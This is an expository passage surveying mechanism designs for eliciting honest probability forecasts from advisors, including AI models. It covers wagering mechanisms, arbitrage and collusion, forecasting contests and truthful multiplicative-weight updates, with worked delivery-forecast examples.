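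This step fails when forecasts determine the action. A trader that corrects the forecast for an action the principal won't take earns nothing, so an error can persist without anyone passing up a profit. Ostrovsky's traders also need a subsidy, and in a decision market a subsidy brings back the motive to steer the decision. The theorem makes the conjecture more plausible but doesn't prove it, and no proof seems to have appeared since. The theorem also doesn't establish how many rounds a principal with a deadline would need.

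Later work found that the theorem is fragile. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) show that small changes in traders' private information can destroy separability, and propose letting traders buy more information as a remedy. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) find that pooling can also fail when some traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike that kind of uncertainty. In that case, the opening price set by an uninformed market maker influences how much information the market gathers.

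Language models do worse than the theory predicts, even when they have no decision to influence. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026), teams of three models traded in 1,772 markets on separable questions that their combined information would settle. The median probability on the correct answer was almost 1 in the two easiest kinds of problem, 0.73 in the third and 0.50 in the hardest, where each trader had to reason about what the others knew about one another. Traders did no better with nine rounds than with three, or when they could post public comments. In 576 further markets in April 2026, stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) did better on the three easier kinds but not on the hardest, where they were confidently wrong less often but stayed near 0.50 more often.

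## Wagering mechanisms: stakes, truthfulness and the budget

Hudson's zero-sum score gives every advisor the same amount to win or lose, even if one knows much more than the others. In a wagering mechanism, each advisor submits a stake along with its forecast, and the principal redistributes the stakes after seeing the outcome. The stake caps the advisor's loss and can also serve as its weight in the combined forecast. The basic theory assumes that forecasts don't affect the outcome, so suppose again that the principal has already chosen a supplier and only wants to know the chance of on-time delivery.

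In parimutuel betting, long used at racetracks, everyone who backs the winner shares the whole pot in proportion to their stakes. Suppose that others have staked $100 on on-time delivery and $50 on late delivery. An advisor that puts the chance of on-time delivery at 0.6 would get back $0.90 on average from a $1 bet on on-time delivery, but $1.18 from a $1 bet on late delivery. It does better by betting against the outcome it thinks more likely, and the principal can infer from its bet only that it puts the chance of on-time delivery below about 0.66.

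Kilgour and Gerchak's zero-sum score gives forecasters an incentive to report their exact probabilities without a subsidy, but only when their stakes are equal. *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2008) extended this to unequal stakes.

### The weighted-score mechanism

Their mechanism compares each advisor's score with the average score of the whole group, where larger stakes count for more. Advisor i's profit is

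mᵢ × (sᵢ − [sum of mⱼsⱼ over all advisors] / M)

Here mᵢ is the advisor's stake, M is the total of all stakes, and sᵢ is the advisor's score under a strictly proper rule whose scores always lie between 0 and 1. That range ensures that no advisor loses more than their stake. It excludes the log score, which has no lower limit, but allows 1 minus the squared error.

Suppose that advisor A reports 0.8, advisor B reports 0.5, and each stakes 1:

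| Delivery | A's score | B's score | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 0.96 | 0.75 | +0.105 | −0.105 |
| Late | 0.36 | 0.75 | −0.195 | +0.195 |

If A believes its own forecast, its expected gain is 0.8 × 0.105 − 0.2 × 0.195 = 0.045. Reporting 0.9 would lower this to 0.040. A does best by reporting honestly because its report affects only its own score, which is strictly proper, and its share of the average is too small to cancel the effect.

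B, which believes 0.5, also expects a profit of 0.045. Their actual profits must add up to zero, so at least one advisor is wrong. If the true chance were 0.65, halfway between their forecasts, both would break even on average. Otherwise, the advisor with the closer forecast profits on average. With more advisors, the mechanism is equivalent to a separate bet of this kind between every pair.

A larger stake raises the expected profit, but by less and less. If A staked 9 against B's 1, A would expect 0.081, less than twice as much as before. However much A staked, it could never expect more than 0.09, because B's stake limits what A can win. Even so, an advisor that expects any profit does best to stake as much as it can, and one that expects a loss does best to stake nothing. Luo and colleagues consider this all-or-nothing choice too coarse a signal for weighting models.

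### What singles out this formula

Adding stakes also fixed a weakness in Kilgour and Gerchak's score. Suppose that A reports 0.8 and two rivals report 0.5. Under their score, A expects 0.09 if it enters once, but a total of 0.12 if it enters twice under different names. The second entry lets A bet on a larger scale than the principal intended. In the weighted-score mechanism, A has to divide its stake between the two identities, and its total profit stays the same.

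Lambert and colleagues call this property sybilproofness, after the term "sybil" for a false identity. They prove that, among mechanisms whose payments vary smoothly with the forecasts, only the weighted-score family has all five of these properties:

- Budget balance: the profits add up to zero.
- Anonymity: what a forecast and stake earn doesn't depend on who submitted them.
- Truthfulness: an advisor's true belief is its only best report, whatever the others report and stake.
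- Normality: if an advisor raises its own expected profit by changing its forecast, nobody else's expected profit rises.
- Sybilproofness: advisors with the same forecast can't change their total profit, or anyone else's, by merging or splitting their stakes.

The proof first uses truthfulness and normality to show that a rival's forecast can add to or subtract from an advisor's payment, but can't change how that payment depends on the advisor's own forecast. If all stakes are equal, Kilgour and Gerchak's form is the only one that also satisfies anonymity and budget balance. Sybilproofness extends the result to unequal stakes, because an advisor that stakes 3 must earn the same as three advisors earn in total when each stakes 1 on the same forecast.

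*An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014) narrows the choice of score by requiring that a forecast closer to the true chance always earns more on average. Only the Brier score meets this condition. If the true chance is 0.10, forecasts of 0.02 and 0.18 are equally far off and have the same expected Brier score, but their expected log scores differ (−0.409 and −0.350). If the principal only needs honesty to pay best, it can still use another bounded, strictly proper score.

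Only weighted-score mechanisms have all five properties, so a principal that wants something these mechanisms lack has to give up at least one of the properties.

### A safe profit from other people's disagreement

The mechanism can pay an advisor for knowing nothing. Suppose that A reports 0.2, B reports 0.8 and C, which has no information, reports 0.5. Each stakes 1:

| Advisor's report | Profit if on time | Profit if late |
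|---|---|---|
| A: 0.2 | −0.33 | +0.27 |
| B: 0.8 | +0.27 | −0.33 |
| C: 0.5 | +0.06 | +0.06 |

C earns 0.06 whatever happens. A report that guarantees a profit in this way is called arbitrage. *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* (Chen, Devanur and colleagues, 2014) shows that such a report exists whenever an advisor's rivals disagree. In this example, any report between about 0.417 and 0.583 guarantees C a profit.

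The mechanism is still truthful. An advisor that believed the probability was 0.9 would expect to gain 0.167 by reporting it, more than the certain 0.06, although it could lose money if delivery were late. To secure the 0.06 deliberately, C would also have to know roughly what the others would report, which is hard when everyone reports at once but may be easier for an advisor that can run copies of its rivals' models.

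Chen, Devanur and colleagues prove that arbitrage arises in a wide class of mechanisms, those in which payments change continuously with the forecast, nobody loses money when all the forecasts agree, and a version of normality holds. Under these conditions, an honest advisor always expects a profit if its rivals disagree with one another. An advisor that is certain delivery will be on time, or certain it will be late, must therefore profit if it is right. Unless one of those two extreme reports already avoids a loss in both outcomes, some report between them earns the same amount in both. An advisor that believed this report would expect a profit, so that amount must be positive.

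### Advisors that coordinate

A and B together lose 0.06 to C in either outcome. They can avoid this loss by both reporting 0.5, in which case all three advisors break even.

A would not normally agree to this without a side bet, since it believes it can expect 0.15 from reporting 0.2. But A and B can also bet privately. If they both report 0.5 and agree that A pays B 0.30 for on-time delivery and B pays A 0.30 for late delivery, each ends up 0.03 better off in both outcomes than with honest reports.

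Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, found this opportunity before Chen, Devanur and colleagues described the single-advisor version. They prove that for yes-or-no events, under any differentiable strictly proper score, advisors who disagree can all give the same report and raise their total payment whatever the outcome. Under the Brier score, that report is the average of their beliefs, weighted by stake. The gain is proportional to the square of the difference between their beliefs, so beliefs of 0.2 and 0.8 yield nine times as much as beliefs of 0.4 and 0.6. Under the log score, the advisors average their log-odds instead. Two advisors with beliefs of 0.2 and 0.5 would both report one third and gain 0.105 in total.

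The result covers Kilgour and Gerchak's score and the weighted-score mechanism, provided that at least one advisor stays outside the coalition, since otherwise the coalition has nobody to win from. Lambert and colleagues stated in 2008 that groups also do best by reporting honestly, but this is true only when the members share one belief.

The advisors can cooperate without knowing it. Chun and Shachter describe a web portal that collects forecasts, submits altered ones and pays each forecaster what they would have earned by reporting honestly. The portal keeps the difference and takes no risk. A company that sells access to several AI models could do the same.

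The harm to the principal depends on how it uses the forecasts. Under the Brier score, the coalition reports its own stake-weighted average, so a principal that averages forecasts by stake gets the same answer as before. But the principal can no longer see that A and B disagreed, and an optimistic principal would now act on 0.5 instead of 0.8.

### Closing the loophole

Chen, Devanur and colleagues remove the single-advisor arbitrage by comparing each advisor's score with the score of the rivals' average forecast, instead of with the average of the rivals' scores. The forecasts of C's rivals average 0.5, so C earns nothing by forecasting 0.5. A's profits in the two outcomes become −0.345 and +0.255, and B's are the reverse. The advisors lose 0.09 in total in either outcome, and the principal keeps it.

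The mechanism remains truthful and sybilproof, and the principal never makes a loss, but it gives up exact budget balance and normality. To see how normality fails, suppose three advisors report 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and the second believes its own forecast. Its rivals average 0.4, so it expects to earn nothing. If the first advisor changes its report to 0.4, which the second considers more accurate, the rivals' average rises to 0.55 and the second advisor expects to earn 0.015.

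The fix also makes coordination more attractive. If A and B both report 0.5, they now save 0.09 between them instead of 0.06. Even a coalition of all three advisors can gain by reducing the principal's profit.

In *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities* (2020), Freeman, Pennock and colleagues construct a strictly proper mechanism that gives coalitions no sure profit as long as all reports stay some distance from 0 and 1. Neyman and Roughgarden extended the approach in 2022 to cover reports of certainty. The original restriction would often matter little with AI models, since developers who train forecasters may already keep probabilities away from the extremes.

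### When advisors learn from one another

The proof that the weighted-score mechanism is truthful assumes immutable beliefs, meaning that an advisor would not change its forecast on seeing the others' reports or stakes. Chen, Devanur and colleagues defend this assumption with the example of an online advertising exchange, where companies bet on whether a user will respond to an advert. The bets take milliseconds, so no company has time to study the others' bets. But speed doesn't guarantee immutable beliefs, because an algorithm could have learned beforehand that a certain rival stakes heavily only when a response is unlikely, and take that into account before any bets appear.

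In their 2014 paper, Lambert and colleagues work through a case of this kind, restated here in terms of deliveries. On-time and late delivery are equally likely. A knows only this and stakes 1, while C knows the outcome and stakes 10. B has a source that reveals half of all late deliveries in advance. B stakes 10 when it learns of a late delivery and otherwise does not take part.

A believes 0.5, but its best report is about 0.494. An advisor's own score counts in proportion to m(1 − m/M), where m is its stake and M is the total staked, so it counts for more when the total is larger. B joins only if delivery will be late, so A's forecast matters slightly more in those cases, and A does best to lean towards predicting late delivery.

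Lambert and colleagues conclude that such biases are usually small enough to ignore. They show that the bias can't exceed the advisor's expected share of the stakes divided by one minus that share, so it shrinks as the number of participants grows. But it can still be large when a principal consults only three or four models. Suppose the advisors' owners set limits that force A to stake 10 and C only 1, while B may still bet only when it is certain. A's score now counts almost six times as much when B joins, and its best report falls from 0.5 to 0.23.

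The problem arises when stakes depend on private information. If the principal fixes all the stakes in advance, the multiplier on A's score is constant, and A does best by reporting honestly even if it would learn a lot from its rivals' forecasts. But a fixed stake no longer shows how confident an advisor is.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, define truthfulness more strictly, requiring honesty to be an advisor's best choice however the others' reports are related to the outcome. They warn that mechanisms designed for fixed beliefs tend to reward misreporting when advisors learn from one another. Lambert and colleagues attribute this incentive to misreport to budget balance, which makes the same forecast count for more or less depending on what others stake. Luo and colleagues avoid the incentive with a mechanism for language models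 that may run a limited deficit.

### Why rational advisors may refuse to bet

As in a market without a subsidy, advisors that learn from one another may decline to take part. Suppose two advisors, A and B, start from a 0.5 chance of on-time delivery, and each receives an independent hint that is right two thirds of the time. A's hint is favourable, so A estimates the chance at 2/3. B's is unfavourable, so B estimates it at 1/3. Each expects to profit from a bet. But if A realises that B is willing to bet against it, A can infer that B's hint was unfavourable and return to 0.5. B can reason the same way, and then they have no disagreement to bet on. If both hints point the same way, the advisors make the same forecast and earn nothing.

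The problem gets worse if one advisor has better information. Suppose B's hint is right 90% of the time. If each advisor stakes $1,000 and reports honestly, A loses about $66 on average. A should therefore stay out, and B then has nobody to bet against.

The no-trade theorem, which Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved in 1982, generalises this reasoning. Traders have no reason to make a zero-sum bet if they share the same prior beliefs, update them rationally and know this about one another. In 2008 Lambert and colleagues replied that people bet anyway, because they are overconfident or start from different beliefs. In their 2014 analysis of rational bettors, they assume that betting has entertainment value. A firm that charges for its model's forecasts is unlikely to value the entertainment, so the principal will probably have to pay it to take part.

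Lambert and colleagues suggest two ways to do so. The principal can add a fixed sum to the pot, which the advisors share according to their stakes and accuracy. A large enough sum also attracts advisors that know nothing, because they get a share just for staking money.

Alternatively, the principal can enter its own forecast and stake. Suppose it stakes $1,000 on a forecast of 0.5 and two advisors each stake $1,000 on the true chance, 0.75. Each advisor then expects to gain about $21, and the principal expects to pay $42. An advisor less accurate than the principal would expect to lose money to it, which discourages uninformed entrants. But the principal is now in the position of an ignorant rival, so if the forecasts also determined the choice of supplier, the advisors could again profit by steering that choice.

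Neither subsidy depends on how useful the forecast is. Raja, Pinson and colleagues (2022), in *A Market for Trading Forecasts*, point out that self-financed wagering ignores the forecast's value to its user. They add a client that posts a question, its own forecast and a price for each unit of improvement on that forecast. The operator combines the advisors' forecasts, weighted by their stakes, and divides the client's payment according to how much each contributed. The advisors also still compete for one another's stakes.

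### Stakes that are never really at risk

When A reported 0.8 and B reported 0.5, A could lose at most 19.5% of its stake and B at most 10.5%. Both would be willing to bet more. If each had staked $1,000, they could make a further bet with the money they were sure to keep. A could use its $805 to buy about 1,238 shares from B at $0.65 each. Each share would pay $1 if delivery was on time. Each advisor would expect an extra profit of $186 from this bet, compared with $45 from the mechanism itself.

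A mechanism is Pareto optimal if it leaves no such bet on the table, meaning that no further deal would make one advisor better off by its own estimate without making another worse off. Freeman, Pennock and Vaughan (2017), in *The Double Clinching Auction for Wagering*, show that the weighted-score mechanism and other existing truthful mechanisms fail this test. They also prove that no mechanism without randomness can have all four of these properties:

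- It is Pareto optimal.
- The principal never makes a loss.
- An honest advisor never expects to lose by taking part.
- Honesty is always at least as good as any other report.

To use up the stakes, the principal could arrange the extra bet itself, at a price halfway between the two forecasts. But this would give A a reason to misreport. By reporting 0.6 instead of its true forecast of 0.8, A would lower the price from $0.65 to $0.55 and raise its expected profit on each share from $0.15 to $0.25.

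The principal therefore has to choose what to give up. Chen, Liu and Wang (2018), in *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms*, compare the main options:

| Mechanism | Budget | Is honesty best? | Can one advisor be sure of a profit? | Pareto optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted-score | Balanced | Strictly | Yes | No |
| No-arbitrage | Principal may profit | Strictly | No | No |
| Double clinching auction | Balanced | Weakly | No | Nearly |
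| Parimutuel consensus | Balanced | No | No | Yes |
| Private wagering | Balanced only on average | Yes | No | No |
| Lottery | Balanced | Yes | No | Yes |

The double clinching auction adapts a type of auction for bidders with limited budgets and leaves almost no worthwhile bets unmade. But it guarantees honesty only weakly, so some false reports may earn as much as the truth. The parimutuel consensus mechanism, which is related to racetrack betting, leaves no worthwhile bets unmade, but an advisor can gain by misreporting. Weaker incentives for honesty are a serious drawback for a principal that needs exact probabilities, especially since the benefit of making more bets goes mainly to the advisors.

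### Lotteries

Chen, Liu and Wang avoid the impossibility result by paying at random. In their lottery, each advisor receives tickets in proportion to what an ordinary wagering mechanism would have paid it, and one ticket wins the whole pot. If delivery is on time, the weighted-score mechanism would pay A 1.105 and B 0.895 from a pot of 2, so A has about a 55% chance of winning. If delivery is late, A's chance is about 40%. A's expected profit is the same as under the weighted-score mechanism, so honesty is still best. The advisors' whole stakes are at risk, which leaves nothing for a further bet.

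The lottery can keep risk-averse advisors honest. Witkowski and colleagues note that when there is only one prize, anyone who prefers winning to losing wants the highest chance of winning, whatever their attitude to risk. But a risk-averse advisor may decline to enter, because a good forecast often loses everything under the lottery.

The lottery's freedom from arbitrage is also mostly technical. If its rivals report 0.2 and 0.8, an advisor that knows nothing and reports 0.5 has a 35.3% chance of winning the pot of 3, whether or not delivery is on time. It can lose its stake, so a profit is no longer certain, but its expected profit is still 0.06.

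A second randomised design helps when the principal's record of outcomes is unreliable. It scores each advisor on a noisy copy of the outcome and corrects for the noise. Suppose the delivery log is wrong a quarter of the time. The principal can take 1.5 times the score for the logged outcome and subtract half the score for the opposite one. If delivery is in fact on time, A's forecast of 0.8 scores 1.26 when the log is right and 0.06 when it is wrong. The average is 0.96, the same as with a perfect log. The principal must know the error rate to make this correction, and it makes payments vary more.

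### Keeping forecasts private

Payments can reveal the forecasts behind them. When B reported 0.5 and lost 0.105 on an on-time delivery, it could use that loss and its own score of 0.75 to calculate A's score of 0.96, and from that A's forecast of 0.8. A firm might not want competitors to learn its model's forecasts. In *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets*, Cummings, Pennock and Vaughan (2016) discuss a similar problem for company employees, who may hesitate to bet openly against their own team's project.

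They randomise the payments so that everyone else's payments together reveal little about any one forecast. Changing that forecast can multiply or divide the probability of any pattern of the others' payments by at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 0.1, the probability can change by at most about 10%.

The mechanism is still truthful and balances its budget on average, but the principal may gain or lose money on any one forecast. Privacy also weakens the reward for accuracy, because an advisor's payment has to respond less to its own report. Privacy is harder to achieve in continuous markets. Cummings and colleagues prove that, under general conditions, a market maker with a limit on its losses can't keep trades private unless the privacy guarantee weakens so quickly that e^ε grows faster than the number of trades.

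## When influence itself is the prize: contests and weights over repeated decisions

Wagering mechanisms reward good forecasts with money, but an advisor may care more about being consulted again. A firm that sells access to a model earns more when customers rely on the model, and a forecaster with a good public record attracts clients. The advisor's reward is then influence over future forecasts, which the principal grants either by picking the advisor as the winner of a contest or by giving it a larger weight.

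Research on this kind of reward assumes that forecasts don't change outcomes. So suppose the principal has already chosen its suppliers and only wants to know how likely each delivery is to be on time.

### Why contests reward exaggeration

Two advisors both believe that a delivery has a 0.7 chance of being on time, and the principal will hire the one with the better score. If both report 0.7, they tie, and each has a 50% chance of being hired. An advisor that reports 0.71 will score better whenever the delivery is on time, so its chance of being hired rises to 70%. Its rival can respond with 0.72, and so on until both report 1. Neither can then gain by changing its report, since an advisor that reported less than 1 would be hired only if the delivery was late. The principal learns which outcome the advisors consider more likely, but not the probability they assign to it.

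A strictly proper score doesn't help. The advisor that reports 0.71 has a slightly lower expected score, but the contest rewards only coming first, by any margin.

A contest can make it impossible for the best advisor to win by reporting honestly. In *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) give an example in which an event has a 0.5 chance of happening and three forecasters report 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. The second wins if the event happens and the third wins if it doesn't, so the first never wins. If the first reported 0 or 1 instead, it would have a 50% chance of winning.

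Contestants do exploit this. Witkowski and colleagues describe how Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball games on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Landgraf built one model of the games and another of what competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

An advisor's best lie is sometimes a small change to its honest prediction rather than an exaggeration. Suppose three advisors predict when a parcel will arrive, and all know that it is equally likely to arrive at any moment in a ten-hour window. If they all say five hours, each wins a third of the time. If one instead says slightly less than five while the others still say five, it wins almost half the time.

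Contest entries can be useful even when forecasters game them. Witkowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which, under one model of what forecasters know, a simple average was more accurate when the forecasts were gamed than when they were honest. But they add that better ways of combining forecasts consistently beat simple averaging and can take advantage of honest reports.

### Awarding the prize by lottery

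Witkowski and colleagues prove that honesty can't be strictly best in any contest where the forecasts and outcomes fully determine the winner. If advisors forecast whether one delivery will be on time, and the rivals' reports are fixed, each report an advisor could give wins always, never, only if the delivery is on time, or only if it is late. An advisor has infinitely many possible reports, so some different reports must win in exactly the same cases, and an advisor who believes one of them has the same chance of winning by giving another. The argument also holds for more deliveries, because the number of cases is still finite.

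The principal therefore has to leave something to chance. Witkowski and colleagues use a lottery in which advisor i wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (sᵢ − average score of the other advisors)

Here n is the number of advisors, and sᵢ is advisor i's score under a strictly proper rule with scores between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus the squared error. This turns the zero-sum score into a chance of winning. If two advisors believe 0.7 and one of them reports honestly, the other's chances are:

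| Other advisor's report | Chance if the higher score wins | Chance in the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (honest) | 50% | 50% |
| 0.71 | 70% | 49.995% |
| 1.00 | 70% | 45.5% |

An advisor still does best by reporting honestly, even if it would learn something from its rivals' forecasts, because it can't affect the scores that the formula subtracts.

A simpler lottery would divide each advisor's score by the total of all the scores, but this would reward lying. Suppose advisor A believes the chance of an on-time delivery is 0.5 and its only rival reports 1. If the delivery is late, the rival scores zero and A is sure to win with any report below 1. A's choice among those reports therefore matters only if the delivery is on time, and reporting 0.8 instead of 0.5 raises its overall chance of winning from 71% to 74%.

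The truthful lottery often picks the less accurate advisor. If an event's true chance is 0.9 and two advisors report 0.9 and 0.5, the better one wins only 58% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no truthful contest can do better with two advisors and one event, provided it treats the advisors alike, its odds change smoothly with the forecasts, and it always favours the more accurate advisor. They also show that no contest of this kind can rank advisors by the log score, because that score has no lower limit.

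With many deliveries, the principal can pick one at random and run the lottery only on that one. This keeps advisors honest even if the deliveries are related, but no advisor's chance of winning can exceed 2/n. Alternatively, the principal can run a separate lottery for each delivery and give the prize to the advisor that wins the most lotteries. With enough independent deliveries, the best advisor is almost certain to win the prize, but this version guarantees honesty only if each advisor believes the deliveries are independent.

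### How many forecasts it takes to find the best advisor

Separate lotteries are slow to single out the best advisor when there are many. With 100 advisors, a perfect one has at most a 2% chance of winning each lottery, while its 99 hopeless rivals have just under 1% each. The perfect advisor needs many deliveries before it is likely to be ahead of its luckiest rival.

Frongillo and colleagues propose a faster contest based on multiplicative weights, a standard method for learning from expert advice. The principal picks an advisor with probability proportional to e^(η × total score), where the step size η controls how strongly the score affects the odds. If η is small, one more forecast changes an advisor's odds almost in proportion to that forecast's score, so an honest report is close to the best one. They prove that if η is below 1/4, any report more than 4η away from an advisor's belief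 is strictly worse for the advisor than some other report, whatever its rivals do. This guarantee is more useful to the principal than one that only limits the gain from lying, since an advisor with little to gain might still report something far from its belief.

The proofs give a number of independent deliveries that is enough to pick a good advisor 95% of the time. "Good" here means that the advisor's average squared distance from the true chances is within 0.1 of the best advisor's:

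| Contest | 3 advisors | 100 advisors |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins, if everyone were honest | 819 | 1,520 |
| Separate lotteries | 5,075 | 444,000 |
| Multiplicative weights | 95,750 | 165,900 |

Frongillo and colleagues conclude that strategic behaviour leaves the principal no worse off, up to a constant factor. Their proof concerns how the required number of deliveries grows, and the constant factor in the table is more than 100. The separate lotteries have the better guarantee for up to about 37 advisors, which covers a principal choosing among a handful of models. The true requirements may be much lower, but even 5,075 independent deliveries is more than most principals will see. The Kaggle contest had 442 contestants and the equivalent of 2,278 events.

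The last row uses a step size of 0.0025, so no sensible advisor would misreport by more than 0.01. Advisors might still waste effort modelling their rivals to find the best small lie. A smaller step size would reduce the reward for this, but the principal would need more deliveries.

A principal may also want to select several advisors each round. Sadeghi and Fazel (2023), in *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts*, note that treating each possible team as a single advisor soon becomes impractical, since 20 advisors can form 15,504 teams of five. One of their methods adds random noise to each advisor's total error and picks the advisors with the lowest noisy totals. Noise from the Laplace distribution, which has fairly thick tails, keeps advisors approximately honest, but noise from the normal distribution doesn't, because its tails are so thin that a small change in a trailing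 advisor's total error can multiply its chance of selection many times over.

### A small lie that raises an advisor's weight

The principal can also keep all its advisors and adjust their weights after every forecast, instead of picking a winner. In the usual multiplicative update, the principal multiplies each advisor's weight by 1 − η × the advisor's squared error, then divides each weight by the total so that the weights add up to 1.

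The second step can reward lying, as Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) show in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*. In their example, advisor A believes that an event has a 0.5 chance of happening, and all its rivals report 0. With two rivals, equal starting weights and a step size of 0.5, A's new weight is:

| Delivery | Total weight before dividing, if A is honest | A's new weight if it reports 0.50 | A's new weight if it reports 0.55 |
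|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 1.875 | 0.46667 | 0.47334 |
| Late | 2.875 | 0.30435 | 0.29794 |
| Average | | **0.38551** | **0.38564** |

If A is honest, its weight before dividing is 0.875 whether or not the delivery is on time. But an on-time delivery halves its rivals' weight, so the total is smaller and each point of A's score is worth more after the division. A therefore does better by leaning towards on-time delivery, the outcome its rivals predict badly. Its best report is about 0.533.

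The gain is tiny, and it shrinks with the step size. With η at 0.05, A's best report in the same example is about 0.504. A principal might reasonably ignore a lie of that size. But Freeman and colleagues point out that having to reason about the algorithm and its rivals to find the best lie is a burden on an advisor. They also show that gradient descent, another common way to adjust weights, rewards misreporting.

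Earlier work by Tim Roughgarden and Okke Schrijvers avoided the problem by assuming that advisors care about their weight before it is divided by the total. Under that assumption, advisors do best by reporting truthfully if the ordinary update uses a proper score. Freeman and colleagues object that this is the wrong measure of influence, because doubling everyone's weight would not change any advisor's influence over the decision.

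### Staking weight instead of money

Freeman and colleagues' remedy is to treat weight as a currency. Before each round, every advisor stakes a fraction η of its weight in the weighted-score wagering mechanism and keeps the rest. If πᵢ is advisor i's weight, ℓᵢ is its squared error and ℓ̄ is the average squared error of all advisors, weighted by π, the stake ηπᵢ comes back as ηπᵢ(1 − ℓᵢ + ℓ̄). Adding the unstaked part, (1 − η)πᵢ, gives the new weight:

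πᵢ × (1 − η(ℓᵢ − ℓ̄))

An advisor gains weight if it was more accurate than average and loses weight otherwise. The wagering mechanism balances its budget, so the new weights add up to 1 and the principal doesn't have to divide them by their total, the step that caused the earlier problem.

An advisor does best by reporting honestly, for the same reason as in the wagering mechanism. Advisor i's error affects its new weight only through the term −ηπᵢ(1 − πᵢ)ℓᵢ, and everything that multiplies ℓᵢ is fixed before the round begins, so the advisor maximises its expected weight by minimising its expected squared error. In the example above, A's expected weight is now 0.36111 if it is honest and 0.36083 if it reports 0.55.

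The stakes come from past rounds, so an advisor learns nothing new from them about the next delivery. An advisor that cares only about its next weight should therefore be honest even if its beliefs aren't immutable.

The principal stakes only a fraction of each advisor's weight. If it staked all of it, even the best advisor overall could lose almost all its weight after one bad forecast when everyone else was right, and could take a long time to recover.

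Regret is the principal's total squared error minus that of the best single advisor. Freeman and colleagues bound it in three steps:

1. The best advisor starts with a weight of 1/n, and each round multiplies that weight by 1 − η(ℓᵢ − ℓ̄). A weight can't exceed 1, so the product of these factors over all rounds is at most n.
2. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − x) is at least −x − x² when x is at most 1/2, shows that regret over T rounds is at most (ln n)/η + ηT. The first term is large if the weights adjust too slowly and the second if they overreact.
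3. The sum is smallest when η = √((ln n)/T), which gives a regret of at most 2√(T ln n).

With three advisors, regret is at most 66 over 1,000 forecasts and 210 over 10,000, or 0.066 and 0.021 per forecast. For comparison, always forecasting 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25 per forecast. The bound holds whether the principal follows one advisor picked at random according to the weights or uses the weighted average of their forecasts. If the principal doesn't know how many rounds there will be, it can restart with a smaller step size each time the number of rounds doubles, which makes the bound about 3.4 times larger.

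Freeman and colleagues tested the truthful update on forecasts of American football games from a contest run by the news site FiveThirtyEight. They used forecasters who had predicted all 267 games in a season, 302 in 2018–19 and 375 in 2019–20. For each group size, they drew ten random groups and ran every algorithm 50 times on each. The truthful update had almost the same regret as the ordinary multiplicative one.

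Both did worse than Hedge, a version of multiplicative weights that uses exponentials. When the principal averages forecasts and scores them by squared error, Hedge's regret can stay below a limit that doesn't grow with the number of rounds. Freeman and colleagues left open whether a truthful algorithm could match this.

The experiment measured the drawbacks of the truthful update but not its benefits, because every algorithm received the same recorded forecasts and nobody could respond to the incentives. The forecasts also came from a contest with a public leaderboard, which may already have led some people to exaggerate.

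### Advisors that look beyond the next round

The weighted-score update is truthful for a myopic advisor, one that cares only about its weight in the next round. For an advisor that looks further ahead, its weight is also its stake in later rounds. With two advisors, the weight the better one expects to gain in the next round is proportional to π(1 − π), where π is its share of the total weight. This gain is largest when the two weights are equal. Extra weight is therefore worth more to the better advisor when it is behind than when it is ahead, so it may give up some expected weight now to make its gains and losses less variable.

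The gain from lying is tiny in Freeman and colleagues' example. Advisor A's belief is 0.7 in the first round and 0.6 in the second, while its rival reports 0.4 and then 0. With a step size of 0.5, A does best by reporting about 0.694 in the first round instead of 0.7, which raises its expected final weight by about four millionths. Freeman and colleagues didn't establish whether the gain is larger in other cases.

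Frongillo and colleagues show that multiplicative weights also keep forward-looking advisors approximately honest. However an advisor weighs future rounds, it will report within 4η of its belief, where η is the step size. With a suitable η, regret is at most 2√(10T ln n), even when measured against the best advisor's true beliefs instead of its reports. For three advisors and 10,000 forecasts, reports would be within about 0.013 of the advisors' beliefs and regret would be at most 663. The proof assumes that advisors' beliefs don't change and that rivals don't react to an advisor's earlier reports, for example by retaliating.

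Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, achieved exact honesty with low regret. Their method builds on the separate lotteries of Witkowski and colleagues, but hands out penalties instead of prizes. Before each new forecast, the principal goes back over every past delivery and does the following:

1. It draws one advisor at random for each delivery.
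2. It gives that advisor a penalty point with a probability of 1/2 plus a quarter of the advisor's squared error on that delivery. The probability is 50% for a perfect forecast and 75% for the worst possible one.
3. It follows the advisor with the fewest penalty points, breaking ties at random.

The principal repeats all the draws before every forecast. An advisor's report on a delivery affects only its own chance of a penalty point for that delivery. This chance rises linearly with the report's squared error, so honesty minimises it. Fewer penalty points always improve the advisor's chance of being followed, so honesty is strictly best for every future round, however much the advisor cares about each one.

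Drawing only one advisor per delivery is essential. If several could receive penalty points for the same delivery, the harm from a point would depend on how an advisor's rivals did, and therefore on the delivery's outcome. An advisor would then lean towards the outcome where a penalty hurts most. Komiyama and colleagues prove that this version fails even with only two advisors and two rounds.

The drawback is higher regret, because each lottery uses only one advisor's error. Komiyama and colleagues prove that regret grows no faster than √(Tn) × log T, compared with √(T log n) when advisors are always honest. Going from 4 to 16 advisors doubles the first expression but raises the second by only 41%. They conjecture that no exactly truthful method can avoid the √(Tn).

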